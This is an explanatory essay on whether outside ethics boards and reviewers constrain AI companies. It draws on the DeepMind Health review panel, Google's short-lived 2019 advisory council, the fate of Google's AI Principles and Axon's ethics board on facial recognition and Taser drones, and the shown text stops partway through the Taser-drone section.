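# Can outside ethics boards and reviewers hold AI companies to their safety commitments?

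## What outside boards and reviewers do, and what counts as constraining a company

AI companies often bring in outsiders to advise them or check their work. The practice grew in the second half of the 2010s, when Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others published ethical principles for AI and set up accompanying committees. It has since extended to the testing of particular models. The leading developers now publish safety frameworks, which state the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. With a new model they usually publish a system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, and some also write a risk report, an argument about how much danger their models pose. In any of these documents, a company may cite the involvement of outsiders as a reason to trust it.

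Safety commitments are an AI company's public promises to do, or not do, something in order to limit harm. Where no law enforces such a promise, outside boards and reviewers are among the few people in a position to hold the company to it. Yet the company usually picks them and decides much of what they see. Outsiders constrain a company when they make it act differently than it otherwise would have and give something up by doing so. For example, a company is constrained if it drops a product and loses the sales because its advisers objected. A company that adopts a suggestion it already liked has received good advice, but it has not been constrained because it gave up nothing.

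### Four bodies with different powers

An external advisory board is a standing group of people from outside a company who advise it but cannot bind it. The company can ignore the board or shut it down. Google shut down its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) in 2019, about a week after announcing it.

An external reviewer is an outside person or organisation that examines a particular model, test or report. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets outside testers examine some of its models before release. Reviewers control little beyond their own findings. An audit is narrower than a review because it checks whether a company did what a stated rule or standard requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of leading AI companies, grades audits by level of assurance and treats the auditor's independence and access to information as separate requirements,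 so on that view the word "audited" alone conveys little.

Some outside bodies have binding power, meaning they can make or block decisions and the company must comply. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) wrote in *How to design an AI ethics board* that they knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions.

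A company's board of directors has far wider authority than any of these. It sets strategy, oversees risk and can replace senior executives, but it governs the firm from within and owes its legal duties to the company. Its power is also limited in practice. OpenAI's directors fired their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

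### How a board's design affects its influence

Schuett and colleagues break the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. Their definition includes committees of employees as well as panels of outsiders. They describe the subject as understudied, and they infer most of their claims about the effects of boards from a handful of examples, without measurements.

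An ethics board might advise the directors on research priorities, partnerships or fundraising. It might also review models before release, interpret the company's published principles, or give employees a trusted place to report misconduct. Schuett and colleagues consider the decision to release a model one of the most important points at which to intervene. Advice on strategy is broader in scope but easier to ignore. It reduces risk only if the directors take risk seriously and have the means to act, and it helps if the board can communicate with them directly. A board can also do harm if staff assume it will catch their mistakes, because they may then assess risks less thoroughly, and a part-time board that can only perform sanity checks will not make up the difference.

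A board's legal structure determines how independent it is and how much it knows about the company. A separate legal entity with a contract can bind the company, and its members have less to fear from management, but it takes longer to learn how the company really works. Employees on an internal committee have the contacts to find things out, but management can disband the committee at will, and its members are vulnerable if they press for something unwelcome. No structure on the list fully provides both independence and inside knowledge. A company also has to agree to the arrangement, and Schuett and colleagues expect that few companies will accept a strong external board, because it would take power away from them.

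Whoever appoints a board's first members has a good deal of control over what follows. Google's choice of two controversial people in 2019 set off petitions among its staff and contributed to the council's end. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a formation committee should often make the first appointments. They think the board would be more independent if it then chose later members itself, because a company that fills the vacancies can gradually steer the board. They would allow a member to be removed only for a special reason and by a special majority, and never for the substance of a decision. Seniority matters more on a board that can only advise, because its influence depends on executives wanting to listen. However members are chosen, the time they give limits what a board can do. Axon, the maker of the Taser, held two official meetings of its ethics board a year and paid members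 $5,000 annually plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. People on those terms can question a plan that the company shows them, but they can hardly go looking for plans it doesn't show them.

A board's decision rules can determine whether it acts at all. A very high quorum, or a requirement for near-unanimity, makes it more likely to do nothing. If only the company can call a special meeting, the board cannot respond properly to an emergency, especially one the company would prefer to handle alone. A contract can make the board's decisions binding, but the worst legal consequence of breaking it is contractual liability, so the company can pay and carry on. Rights attached to shares are usually firmer, since a court can enforce them directly. Anthropic, another AI developer, gave a trust a special class of its shares, with the power to elect some of its directors. Boards that only advise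 can have a milder rule. At the drug company Merck, leaders who reject the digital ethics board's advice must explain the decision in writing, according to IMD's *Is your executive energy built for the boardroom?*

A company that funds an outside board directly can use the money to influence it. To reduce that influence, Meta funds its board through a trust, several years ahead. Getting information is a harder problem than funding. Outsiders know only what is public and what the company chooses to share, and managers may omit information, send it late or bury it in long documents, sometimes unintentionally. Board members can check what they are told against the accounts of employees they trust. A board with its own budget can also commission an audit or a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

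### Influence without a veto

Most outside bodies can't stop a company from acting, but they may still change what it does, most simply by telling it something it doesn't know. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) recalls that Google chose her and the other members of its council partly for knowledge it lacked in-house and partly because they were likely to say exactly what they thought. Telling executives about a danger may be enough if they have overlooked it, but more information will do little if they already know about the danger and have decided to accept it.

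Timing also matters because advice is easier to follow early. Before a company has settled a policy or announced a product, a change takes some redrafting. Afterwards, it may mean losing contracts, delaying a launch and damaging an executive's standing. A board that first learns of a plan from the press release has therefore lost most of its leverage.

If a board can publish its advice, customers, journalists, employees and shareholders can see when the company has rejected it, which Schuett and colleagues think could provoke a public outcry. A board without the right to publish has to rely on the company's goodwill or on leaks. Axon's board published its own reports, and Google's council was to publish a summary of its discussions, but Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee does not disclose the reasons for its decisions.

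The arrangement improves the company's reputation, and members can put that benefit at risk by resigning or threatening to. Schuett and colleagues list the bad publicity from resignations among a board's few non-legal means of pressure, along with employee departures, which hurt a company most when skilled staff are scarce. But members can resign only once. After that they no longer see documents or attend meetings, and the company can appoint more compliant replacements. The threat also works only if the company values their association with it more than the plan they object to.

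### The charge of ethics washing

Critics think outside ethics oversight mostly benefits the company. Ethics washing means using the appearance of ethical oversight to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Wagner (2018) made this charge early, in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*. He argued that policymakers who could not or would not regulate technology were turning to "ethics" as the soft option, so that it had become the new industry self-regulation. His example was a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people was transferred without a legal basis.

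Wagner listed six minimum conditions for taking ethics work seriously, including early and regular participation by outsiders, independent external oversight, and openness about why the company made its decisions. He also wanted companies to state what happens when their ethical commitments conflict with the law. An advisory board that the company consults late and in private would fail most of these conditions.

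People who had worked inside such efforts made similar complaints. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, accused technology companies of cultivating ethical debate to stall real regulation in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the group's own guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites Metzinger together with Rodrigo Ochigame, a former member of an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, who described talk of "ethical AI" as strategically aligned with an effort to avoid enforceable restrictions.

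Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, criticizes both companies that use moral language as a front and critics who respond by dismissing moral philosophy altogether. In the fuller version of her article, in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), she makes three arguments against corporate ethics work, including ethics boards. First, the work tends to do little good because the company funds it, limits its scope and makes the final decisions. Second, it loses much of its worth as moral inquiry when the people doing it are not allowed to question the business itself. They might, for example, ask a company to fix a face recognition system that is less accurate for Black people, but not ask whether the police should have the system at all. Third, even a board that does some good can make a contested practice look settled, creating what she calls a "legitimacy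 buffer" that shields the company from critics and legislators.

The charge of ethics washing has lasted. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics washing as treating ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint", while product plans, release cycles and partnerships drive the real decisions. The charge can be partly tested for outside boards, because a well-documented case can help settle whether a given board changed a company's conduct. The legitimacy buffer is much harder to test, because that requires knowing what laws or public pressure would have come about without the board.

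Bryson, a researcher Google appointed to its 2019 council, replies from a member's perspective. Google closed the council a few weeks before its first meeting. The members were to spend a day, at least a quarter of the time Google expected of them, looking for faults in a draft policy on face recognition. The council was useful as a way to tell the company things its own staff would not think of while the policy could still change, and nobody had ever meant it to have executive control. If this had worked, the public would have seen a somewhat better policy and no sign of a dispute.

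Bryson gives a good reason to think that a board without a veto can be useful, since companies do have drafts that need improving. But the evidence is weak, because the council never met and, as Bryson says, "We'll never know" what it might have achieved. Bietti's point about legitimacy also still applies, since a board can improve the details of a policy while its existence makes a law less likely. And better advice is a constraint in the sense above only when the company gives up something it wants in order to follow it.

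### Three questions for each case, and two limits on the answers

The same questions apply to every board and reviewer, whatever its title or legal form:

1. Did the company consult the body before it made the decision?
2. Did the company follow advice that cost it something?
3. Did the result last?

Prior consultation is the easiest to establish, because announcements, reports and resignation letters usually carry dates. If a company did not consult its board first, members who learn of the plan late can still object in public and force the company to back down. In that case, the change came from pressure, and the company's promise to take advice had little effect.

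A constrained company may lose sales, delay a release, drop a product or admit something it would rather not have admitted. Without some such sacrifice, it is very hard to tell whether the board influenced the company or the company already agreed. It also matters how long the change lasts, because a company can give way while the newspapers are watching and go back to its plan a year later. It can also keep the rule and close the board that proposed it. That is still a success of a kind, though nobody from outside remains to object if the company changes its mind.

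The answers can prove only so much, partly because quiet successes rarely reach the public. In April 2018 Eric Horvitz, then a director at Microsoft's research labs, said in a lecture that "significant sales have been cut off" after reviews by Aether, an internal committee that he describes as giving guidance to Microsoft's senior leadership. If that is right, the reviews cost Microsoft significant revenue, which is strong evidence that the committee constrained the company. But Horvitz named no customers or applications, and Microsoft gave no further details when GeekWire asked. A company may have decent reasons for such silence, such as protecting the confidentiality of a customer it turned away. The public record therefore probably contains too many disputes and too few cases of advice that worked. That doesn't justify assuming there are many hidden successes, though, because a company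 that has made a costly concession has a strong reason to publicize it.

The other limit is that a company may do what its advisers wanted for reasons of its own. In June 2020 IBM announced that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition software, and Amazon and Microsoft soon made similar announcements. Ethicists had been warning about the technology, but in *Technology Ethics in Action*, Bietti attributes IBM's decision to political pressure after the death of George Floyd in Minneapolis rather than to the company's internal ethics work. Lawsuits, lost customers and the prospect of a new law can also change a company's plans in ways that are wrongly credited to its advisers. The best evidence against such explanations is a dated record of what the company planned, what the outsiders advised and why the company then changed course. A rule like Merck's produces some of that record,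 but only when the company rejects the advice.

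## Two panels that Google closed: the DeepMind Health reviewers and the 2019 advisory council

Between 2016 and 2018 an outside panel examined DeepMind Health, the medical arm of Google's AI laboratory. The panel published two annual reports and DeepMind replied to both, so anyone can compare what the panel asked for with what the company did. Google cancelled its 2019 advisory council before it met, so there is far less evidence to examine.

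### What the DeepMind Health reviewers could do

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, began working with the Royal Free, a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), in July 2015. DeepMind was developing Streams, a mobile app that alerts doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, a sudden damage to the kidneys with few early symptoms. The app used a standard NHS formula and no AI. In October and November 2015, the Royal Free gave DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients to test the app.

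DeepMind founded its health unit in February 2016 and announced the review panel at the same time. Accounts differ on whether the panel was a response to criticism. In July 2017, DeepMind (2017) said that it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism", whereas Research Professional News described the panel as a response to concerns about the Royal Free project. The February announcement supports DeepMind's account because it came before *New Scientist* published its critical article about the data in April 2016, but the Science Media Centre dates the invitation to June. On either account, the panel came too late to advise on the transfer of the records, which was the most disputed thing DeepMind Health did.

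Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, chose all nine DeepMind Health reviewers. He wrote that he had not known any of them and had wanted people who would be angry and critical. The reviewers elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as their chair.

The DeepMind Health reviewers had generous terms. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's first report (2017), members signed no secrecy agreement and could speak freely to the press. They ran their own secretariat, and their only obligation was to publish a report each year. DeepMind gave them an annual budget of £50,000, which they could spend on any outside expert without its permission. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind raised the budget when they asked. Members worked unpaid as a mark of independence, and some ended up out of pocket.

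The reviewers used these powers well. A lawyer at Mills & Reeve read DeepMind's unredacted contracts and checked its conduct against data protection law, which comes close to an audit. First Base Technologies, a security company, tested the app and the data centre for two weeks and found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium. Medical specialists assessed whether the projects would help patients, and ergonomics consultants examined how staff would use the app on a ward. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies handling sensitive data should follow DeepMind's example.

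The panel was much less effective on the 1.6 million records. Its lawyer concluded that DeepMind had only been a "data processor", handling the records on the hospital's behalf, so the hospital was responsible for any breach of data protection law during testing. The panel had no authority to examine the hospital and declined to comment further. Within days of its report, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act when it handed over the records. The ICO agreed with the panel's lawyer that the hospital was responsible, but patients learned of the breach from the ICO rather than the panel.

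The reviewers also left some questions unasked despite their broad access. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, said that the panel had "full access to our work". Yet Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data* reports that when journalists asked how DeepMind's plans for the Royal Free had changed over time, the panel member Eileen Burbidge replied that the reviewers had not discussed this with the company. It was an obvious question to ask, because DeepMind had collected so many records for a kidney app.

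### What they asked for and what DeepMind did

DeepMind accepted most of the 2017 recommendations. In its point-by-point reply, *Independent Reviewers* (2017), the company promised to publish all its future NHS contracts with minimal redactions, fix the security weaknesses and hold consultation events for patients. It also agreed to pay each reviewer £6,157 a year, the standard rate for an NHS non-executive director.

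A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that DeepMind had published its newest hospital contracts and dealt with the security findings. DeepMind had also replaced a button in the app that asked clinicians whether they would see a patient, because the ergonomics consultants worried that a yes or no could be ambiguous. Clinicians now had three options, one of which kept the alert in the inbox until someone had dealt with it. The change was small, but it came from outsiders and could matter to a patient whose kidneys are failing.

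Most of this advice was easy for DeepMind to follow. Publishing its contracts exposed their terms to competitors and critics, but the company had already published three before promising to do so. DeepMind wanted a safe app that nurses would use and needed patients' trust, and the panel mostly helped it achieve those goals.

However, DeepMind changed little in response to concerns about its relationship with Google. In 2017 the panel criticized the company for doing too little to address public fears that Google would get the data. In 2018 it reported that this failure was still just as noticeable. It also asked whether Alphabet, which owned both Google and DeepMind, could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, or whether a new chief executive could drop the promises. The panel wanted DeepMind Health to find ways to entrench its separation from Alphabet, state exactly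 what data it could ever pass to other parts of the group, and explain how it meant to make money.

The panel also singled out a promise on DeepMind's website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". A breast cancer project was about to use Google's cloud storage, and the panel pointed out that some people might think DeepMind was already breaking that promise. The panel considered the storage secure and did not object to it, but wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant.

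DeepMind replied on 15 June 2018 in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). King wrote that the company was still developing its business model and would share its ideas later. He pointed to the contracts that gave hospitals control of their data. He did not mention Google or Alphabet, or explain how DeepMind would keep its voluntary promises if its leadership changed or its owner ordered otherwise.

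The reviewers' terms also changed that year, mostly in the company's favor. DeepMind had agreed to their request for staggered three-year appointments, but the new appointments were for one year at a time, with a suggested limit of three. DeepMind's Head of Applied AI would have the final say on each new member. DeepMind also asked for at least five working days' notice of anything the reviewers planned to publish outside the annual report, which is a fairly ordinary courtesy, and the panel accepted. The panel had begun with almost no rules, and some of the new ones gave the company more control over who sat on it and for how long, though none amounted to censorship.

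### The move to Google

On 13 November 2018, five months after the panel asked for a firmer separation from Alphabet, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. It called the move a major milestone and did not mention the panel. The public learned the panel's fate from the press. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that DeepMind had confirmed it would scrap the panel, at least in its existing form. A spokesperson quoted in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* said the panel had overseen DeepMind Health as a British entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort.

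Google talked for a while about restructuring the DeepMind Health review panel. In April 2019, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google was disbanding it. Members had reportedly questioned their access to information, how much force their recommendations had, and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google.

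Google closed the panel without announcing a successor. The company reasonably argued that a panel built around the NHS would need new members and expertise to oversee a worldwide business, but that was a reason to enlarge the panel. In 2018, the reviewers had also written 12 principles that they said should apply across the world. DeepMind had agreed to let them judge its work against those principles every year, but they never got to do so.

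Critics thought the move broke DeepMind's promise about patient data. Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University's law school, called it "trust demolition". Dominic King, who led the health team, replied that the contracts had not moved to Google "at this stage" and would not move without the hospitals' consent (Computer Weekly, *DeepMind won’t share patient data with Google ‘at this stage’*). The Royal Free likewise told Digital Health that nothing would change unless it agreed (*Royal Free*, 2018).

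The hospital did agree, and in September 2019 it signed new contracts with Google Health UK to replace those with DeepMind (Royal Free London, *NHS and technology leaders agree groundbreaking partnership*). DeepMind (2019) announced that month that the transfer was complete and named three hospital trusts that would continue to use Streams. A fourth trust, Yeovil, had signed a contract by the time of the panel's second report but was not on the list.

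Whether DeepMind kept its promise depends on what "connected" meant, which the panel had asked it to explain. If it meant that nobody would combine hospital records with people's Google accounts or use them for advertising, there is no public evidence that Google did either. Many patients probably took it to mean that Google would not handle their records at all, and in that sense DeepMind kept the promise only until September 2019. The first agreement with the Royal Free, in 2015, had been in the name of Google UK. After the criticism in *New Scientist*, DeepMind and the hospital replaced it with a much better one in DeepMind's own name, but three years later the work went back to a Google company.

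The hospitals kept legal control over the data after the move because it was in their contracts and Google needed their signatures. The website promise had no such protection. The reviewers had identified this weakness in June 2018 but had no way to make DeepMind fix it.

Google told Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust that it planned to shut down Streams, and the trust stopped using the app at the end of July 2021, according to the trust's *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care*. In 2022 a patient named Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million people whose records DeepMind had received. Claims Journal's *Google Defeats UK Privacy Lawsuit Over Medical Data Deal* (2024) reports that the High Court rejected the case because he had no prospect of showing that the companies had misused private information about every person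 in the group. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in *Prismall v Google* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024). The case failed because it was brought for everyone at once, so the outcome is little evidence of whether DeepMind should have had the records.

### The council that never met

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, when the health panel's future was still uncertain. The council was meant to help with Google's AI Principles, a set of public commitments from June 2018. Google wrote them after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the US Department of Defense.

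Google announced the council at a conference run by MIT Technology Review, whose article *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) said that the team would "determine how ethical Google's AI projects are". In its list of members, Google (2019) described a more modest role, in which the council would consider complex challenges and offer "perspectives to inform our work". Kent Walker, the executive in charge, said that he wanted to see what agenda the members would set, according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*. The council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and its likely topics included face recognition and fairness in machine learning.

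Google appointed eight people to the council. Five were academics: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the computer scientists De Kai and Joanna Bryson, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. William Burns was a former US deputy secretary of state. The other two appointments drew most of the objections. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, which looked provocative so soon after Project Maven. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had publicly opposed legal protections for transgender people.

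Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying he did not think the council was the right forum for him to work on fairness and inclusion in AI. Two days later a group of Google employees published a petition asking the company to remove James, and more than 2,000 of their colleagues signed it. The employees argued that a person with her views should not advise on a technology that often works badly for the groups she opposed. Floridi publicly called her appointment a grave error and said he had also advised Google to remove her.

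Bryson stayed on the council and defended her decision to serve. She told critics on Twitter that she knew worse things about another member. She saw the council as a way to give Google frank advice, so she had little reason to leave over a disagreeable colleague when leaving would only mean that Google heard fewer objections.

Google closed the council on 4 April. In a note added to the original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote that the council could not function as Google had wanted "in the current environment". The company was "going back to the drawing board" and would find other ways to get outside opinions.

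Some critics thought the council would have achieved little whoever sat on it. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, called it toothless and doubted that four meetings were enough for unpaid people to understand everything Google was doing. Google had given it no stated power over any product or policy. The members had no say in who else was appointed, and the company had not promised to follow or even answer their recommendations. On paper they were worse off than the DeepMind reviewers, who had a budget, a staff and a free choice of experts.

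The argument against the protest is that it destroyed something useful. James wrote in the *Washington Post* that she had wanted to help Google make AI more responsible but had met with hostility. Her complaint has some force even for people who dislike her politics, because Google's products also affect conservatives, and a council made up only of people Google's staff agreed with would have missed some objections. The employees could fairly reply that a council can have a range of opinion without including someone who opposes equal legal treatment for some of the people those products affect.

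But the petitioners asked Google to remove one person. Google could have done that, or kept her and accepted the anger. Instead, it closed the council. The protest made the council embarrassing, but the company decided to end it. There was no agreed procedure for replacing a member, and the members had no standing to object when Google cancelled the council. Google could end it whenever it no longer found the council worth the trouble, and did so after nine days.

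### What became of the AI Principles

Google kept the 2018 version of its principles for almost six years after it closed the council. That version had seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and listed four kinds of application that Google said it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

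Some evidence suggests that these commitments cost Google money. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive. In any case, no outside board was involved. The pressure had come from employees, who had skills that Google needed and could refuse to work on a project or leave.

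On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its AI principles with a shorter set and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance. It promised instead human oversight, due diligence and feedback in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that democracies should lead its development amid global competition, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

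That position can be defended, since a democratic country may need AI for its defense and the old wording about weapons left much open to interpretation. But a flat refusal to build something is easier to check than a promise of appropriate oversight, so the new text makes it harder for outsiders to show that Google has broken its word. Manyika and Hassabis named no outside body that Google had consulted about the change. Google had closed the council that might have discussed the change back in 2019, and had not set up another like it.

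The council could not have blocked the revision. It might have got Google to explain itself before the decision, or at least published an objection, but only if it had survived until 2025 with members who were willing to object and free to publish.

### Consultation, cost and duration

DeepMind consulted its reviewers before some decisions, mainly about the design of the app and its work with patients. There is no sign that it consulted them before joining Google, and it could not have consulted them about the original transfer of records. The 2019 council did worse on this test because Google cancelled it before its members could examine the draft policy on face recognition.

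The health panel won real improvements from DeepMind but few sacrifices. DeepMind spent money on security fixes and patient events, and it published contracts that many companies would have kept private. These concessions constrained DeepMind only weakly, because they also helped it sell Streams to hospitals. The advice that would have required the largest sacrifice was to make the separation from Alphabet hard to undo, and within months the company did the opposite. Google closed the 2019 council before it gave any advice.

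Little of what the health panel achieved lasted. New contracts with Google replaced the improved hospital contracts, though the hospitals kept control of the data, and the improved app was discontinued in 2021. The panel's two reports are its most durable result. They are still public and include the reviewers' June 2018 warning about Alphabet. The date of the move to Google shows that the company gave the warning little weight.

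## Axon's ethics board: facial recognition, Taser drones and nine resignations

Axon makes the Taser stun gun and is the largest US producer of police body cameras. It kept its ethics board for four years, far longer than Google kept its 2019 council, and followed some of the board's advice. In 2019 the board advised against facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon waited more than six years before testing it on police patrols. In 2022 the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers, but less than three weeks later Axon announced that it was developing them for schools.

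### What the board could see and say

Axon founded the board in 2018 to advise the company on AI products for the police. Jeremy Gillula, one of the board's first members, said in MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data* that the board could not force anyone at Axon to act, and that its power was "the ability to speak".

When the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* came out in 2019, the board had eleven members from computer science, law, privacy, civil liberties and policing. Axon chose the first members, then added people whom the sitting members had suggested and ratified. Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar method for keeping a board independent. But most of the civil liberties and racial justice campaigners whom Axon invited declined to join. In April 2018, the month of the board's first meeting, about 40 civil rights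 groups wrote to its members. They argued that no safeguard could make live facial recognition on body cameras acceptable, and that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it centered on people from heavily policed communities.

The members who did join had good access. They met for two days at a time, and Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, regularly attended with the staff responsible for the products. They sent written questions to engineers and reported that Axon had never refused them information. Early on, Axon spent so much of each meeting presenting products that the members had little time to discuss them. They also learned about one product only shortly before the meeting where they were to debate it. After they complained, Axon sent briefings in advance and scheduled meetings with its product timelines in mind. The Policing Project, a nonprofit center at New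 York University's law school, ran the agenda and did the staff work. Its director, the law professor Barry Friedman, sat on the board, and Axon gave the center $20,000 towards its costs.

Each member signed a limited secrecy agreement, which was one reason some campaigners stayed away. It covered products still in development, and members could speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public. The Axon AI Ethics Board wrote in 2019 that its discussions appeared to have changed which products Axon developed. That influence is hard to measure because members had to keep confidential what they knew about products Axon abandoned before making them public, including any it dropped on the board's advice.

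Axon also promised in writing to consult the board. When considering a new technology with substantial ethical risks, the company would give members a chance to discuss the pros and cons. It would also consult them "before launching a product that raises ethical concerns". The promise covered plans as well as finished products, which became important in 2022.

When Axon launched the board, it said it would publish one or two reports a year on the board's work, according to Biometric Update's *Axon creates AI focused ethics board*. The board released two reports in 2019, on facial recognition and license plate readers, and a review of its 2020 work in February 2021 (dates from the Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board*). The license plate report came after Axon announced that it would enter that market, and in it the board called for regulation of the whole industry.

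### The 2019 advice on facial recognition

Axon's software could already find a face in a video, and the company was working on tracking that face from frame to frame. Police need both abilities to blur bystanders before releasing footage. The board supported this work but objected to face matching, in which software compares a face with a database to identify the person.

Axon had no face-matching product when the board took up the question. The company told members that none of its staff were working on one, though it was doing research and following the field. The members therefore tested the idea on three hypothetical uses they thought relatively uncontroversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten her license, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short local "most wanted" list.

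Each use was more complicated than it looked. The members could not tell how much good the first would do, because they did not know how often officers take drivers to the station only to identify them. Asking for the driver's consent would not solve much, because people often feel unable to refuse a police officer. A system that used lists of wanted people to find dangerous fugitives could easily end up enforcing unpaid fines, because most open warrants in the United States are for minor offenses.

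The board's main conclusion was that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. A claim of 99% accuracy, which a supplier may make, means little without the test conditions, and body cameras move and often film faces in bad light and from a distance. The software also made more mistakes with people of color, women and the young. The members preferred to discuss errors as false positives, where the software flags the wrong person, and false negatives, where it misses someone on the list. Reducing one usually increases the other. When the police are looking for suspects, a false positive can be the worse mistake because it prepares an officer for a confrontation with an innocent person.

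The board wanted face matching kept off body cameras at least until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. It left open whether the technology could be justified even then. It said that no police force should adopt facial recognition without an open democratic process, and it refused to endorse a system that customers could completely customize. It asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching products, either for its cameras or for Evidence.com, its online service for storing police evidence.

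Axon replied on 27 June 2019, the day the report came out. Smith said the current technology "raises serious ethical concerns" (quoted in *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment*, 2019). The company committed itself not to sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time" (The Register, 2019).

Axon promised less than the board had asked for. The board wanted it to stop developing face matching products, but Axon promised only not to sell them on body cameras for the time being, and said it would continue its research. The Register pointed out at once that this was not a permanent ban, and the digital rights group EFF cited the same gap as a reason for passing laws. Yet Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board* lists the recommendation not to develop face matching and adds that Axon agreed to it. As with DeepMind's promise that health data would never be "connected"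 to Google accounts, the public could easily take the commitment to mean more than the company had promised. However, the board's own objection was also conditional, and it expected to return to the subject as the technology improved.

The board easily passes the test of prior consultation here because it gave its advice before there was a product to withdraw. It is harder to tell how much Axon lost by following the advice. Smith later wrote that police agencies had wanted facial recognition, so the company probably gave up some sales. But it had not been building the product, and the board noted that a body camera's battery could not support continuous scanning through a shift. Civil rights groups had also campaigned against the idea since before the board first met. Axon might well have waited without the board's advice, but it might not have said so publicly or given reasons that others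 could later hold against it.

The board's influence looks more like a constraint in another case. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members credit their influence for Axon's withdrawal of a new software tool that collected data from social media. Axon gave up a tool it already had, although the members do not say what it was worth to the company.

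### A year's work on a Taser drone

Axon told the board in 2021 that it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. People at Axon had been discussing the idea since at least 2019. In *The End of Killing*, a book published that year, Smith imagined a drone stopping a gunman at a daycare center.

The board spent more than a year on the proposal, which *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. A subcommittee did the research, questioned Axon's staff and drafted recommendations for the full board. Axon agreed that the board would publish a report on its decision.

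A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun, which works from further away. A drone could carry the Taser to the person while the officer stayed back. Police in the United States had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the previous year, and the whole board agreed that a device that might reduce that number deserved serious study. It therefore considered only the version its members found most persuasive, a small pilot in which police would use the drone when going near someone would endanger an officer.

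Before voting, the members wrote the rules for such a pilot. The drone would never carry a lethal weapon, and it would fire only if a human decided to. A supervisor would have to confirm that each use was lawful before the weapon unlocked. Local lawmakers would have to authorize the program, and police would have to publish a report after every use. Any software that helped aim the weapon would need an independent audit for racial and other bias. Axon would be able to disable the equipment of a customer who misused it.

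Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce force. Only three studies provided much evidence about cause and effect, and their results conflicted. In Chicago, officers with Tasers used force 10% more often overall and used their guns no less often, although use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, but this was a training exercise where nobody was in danger. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, but the officers who carried them may already have been more aggressive.

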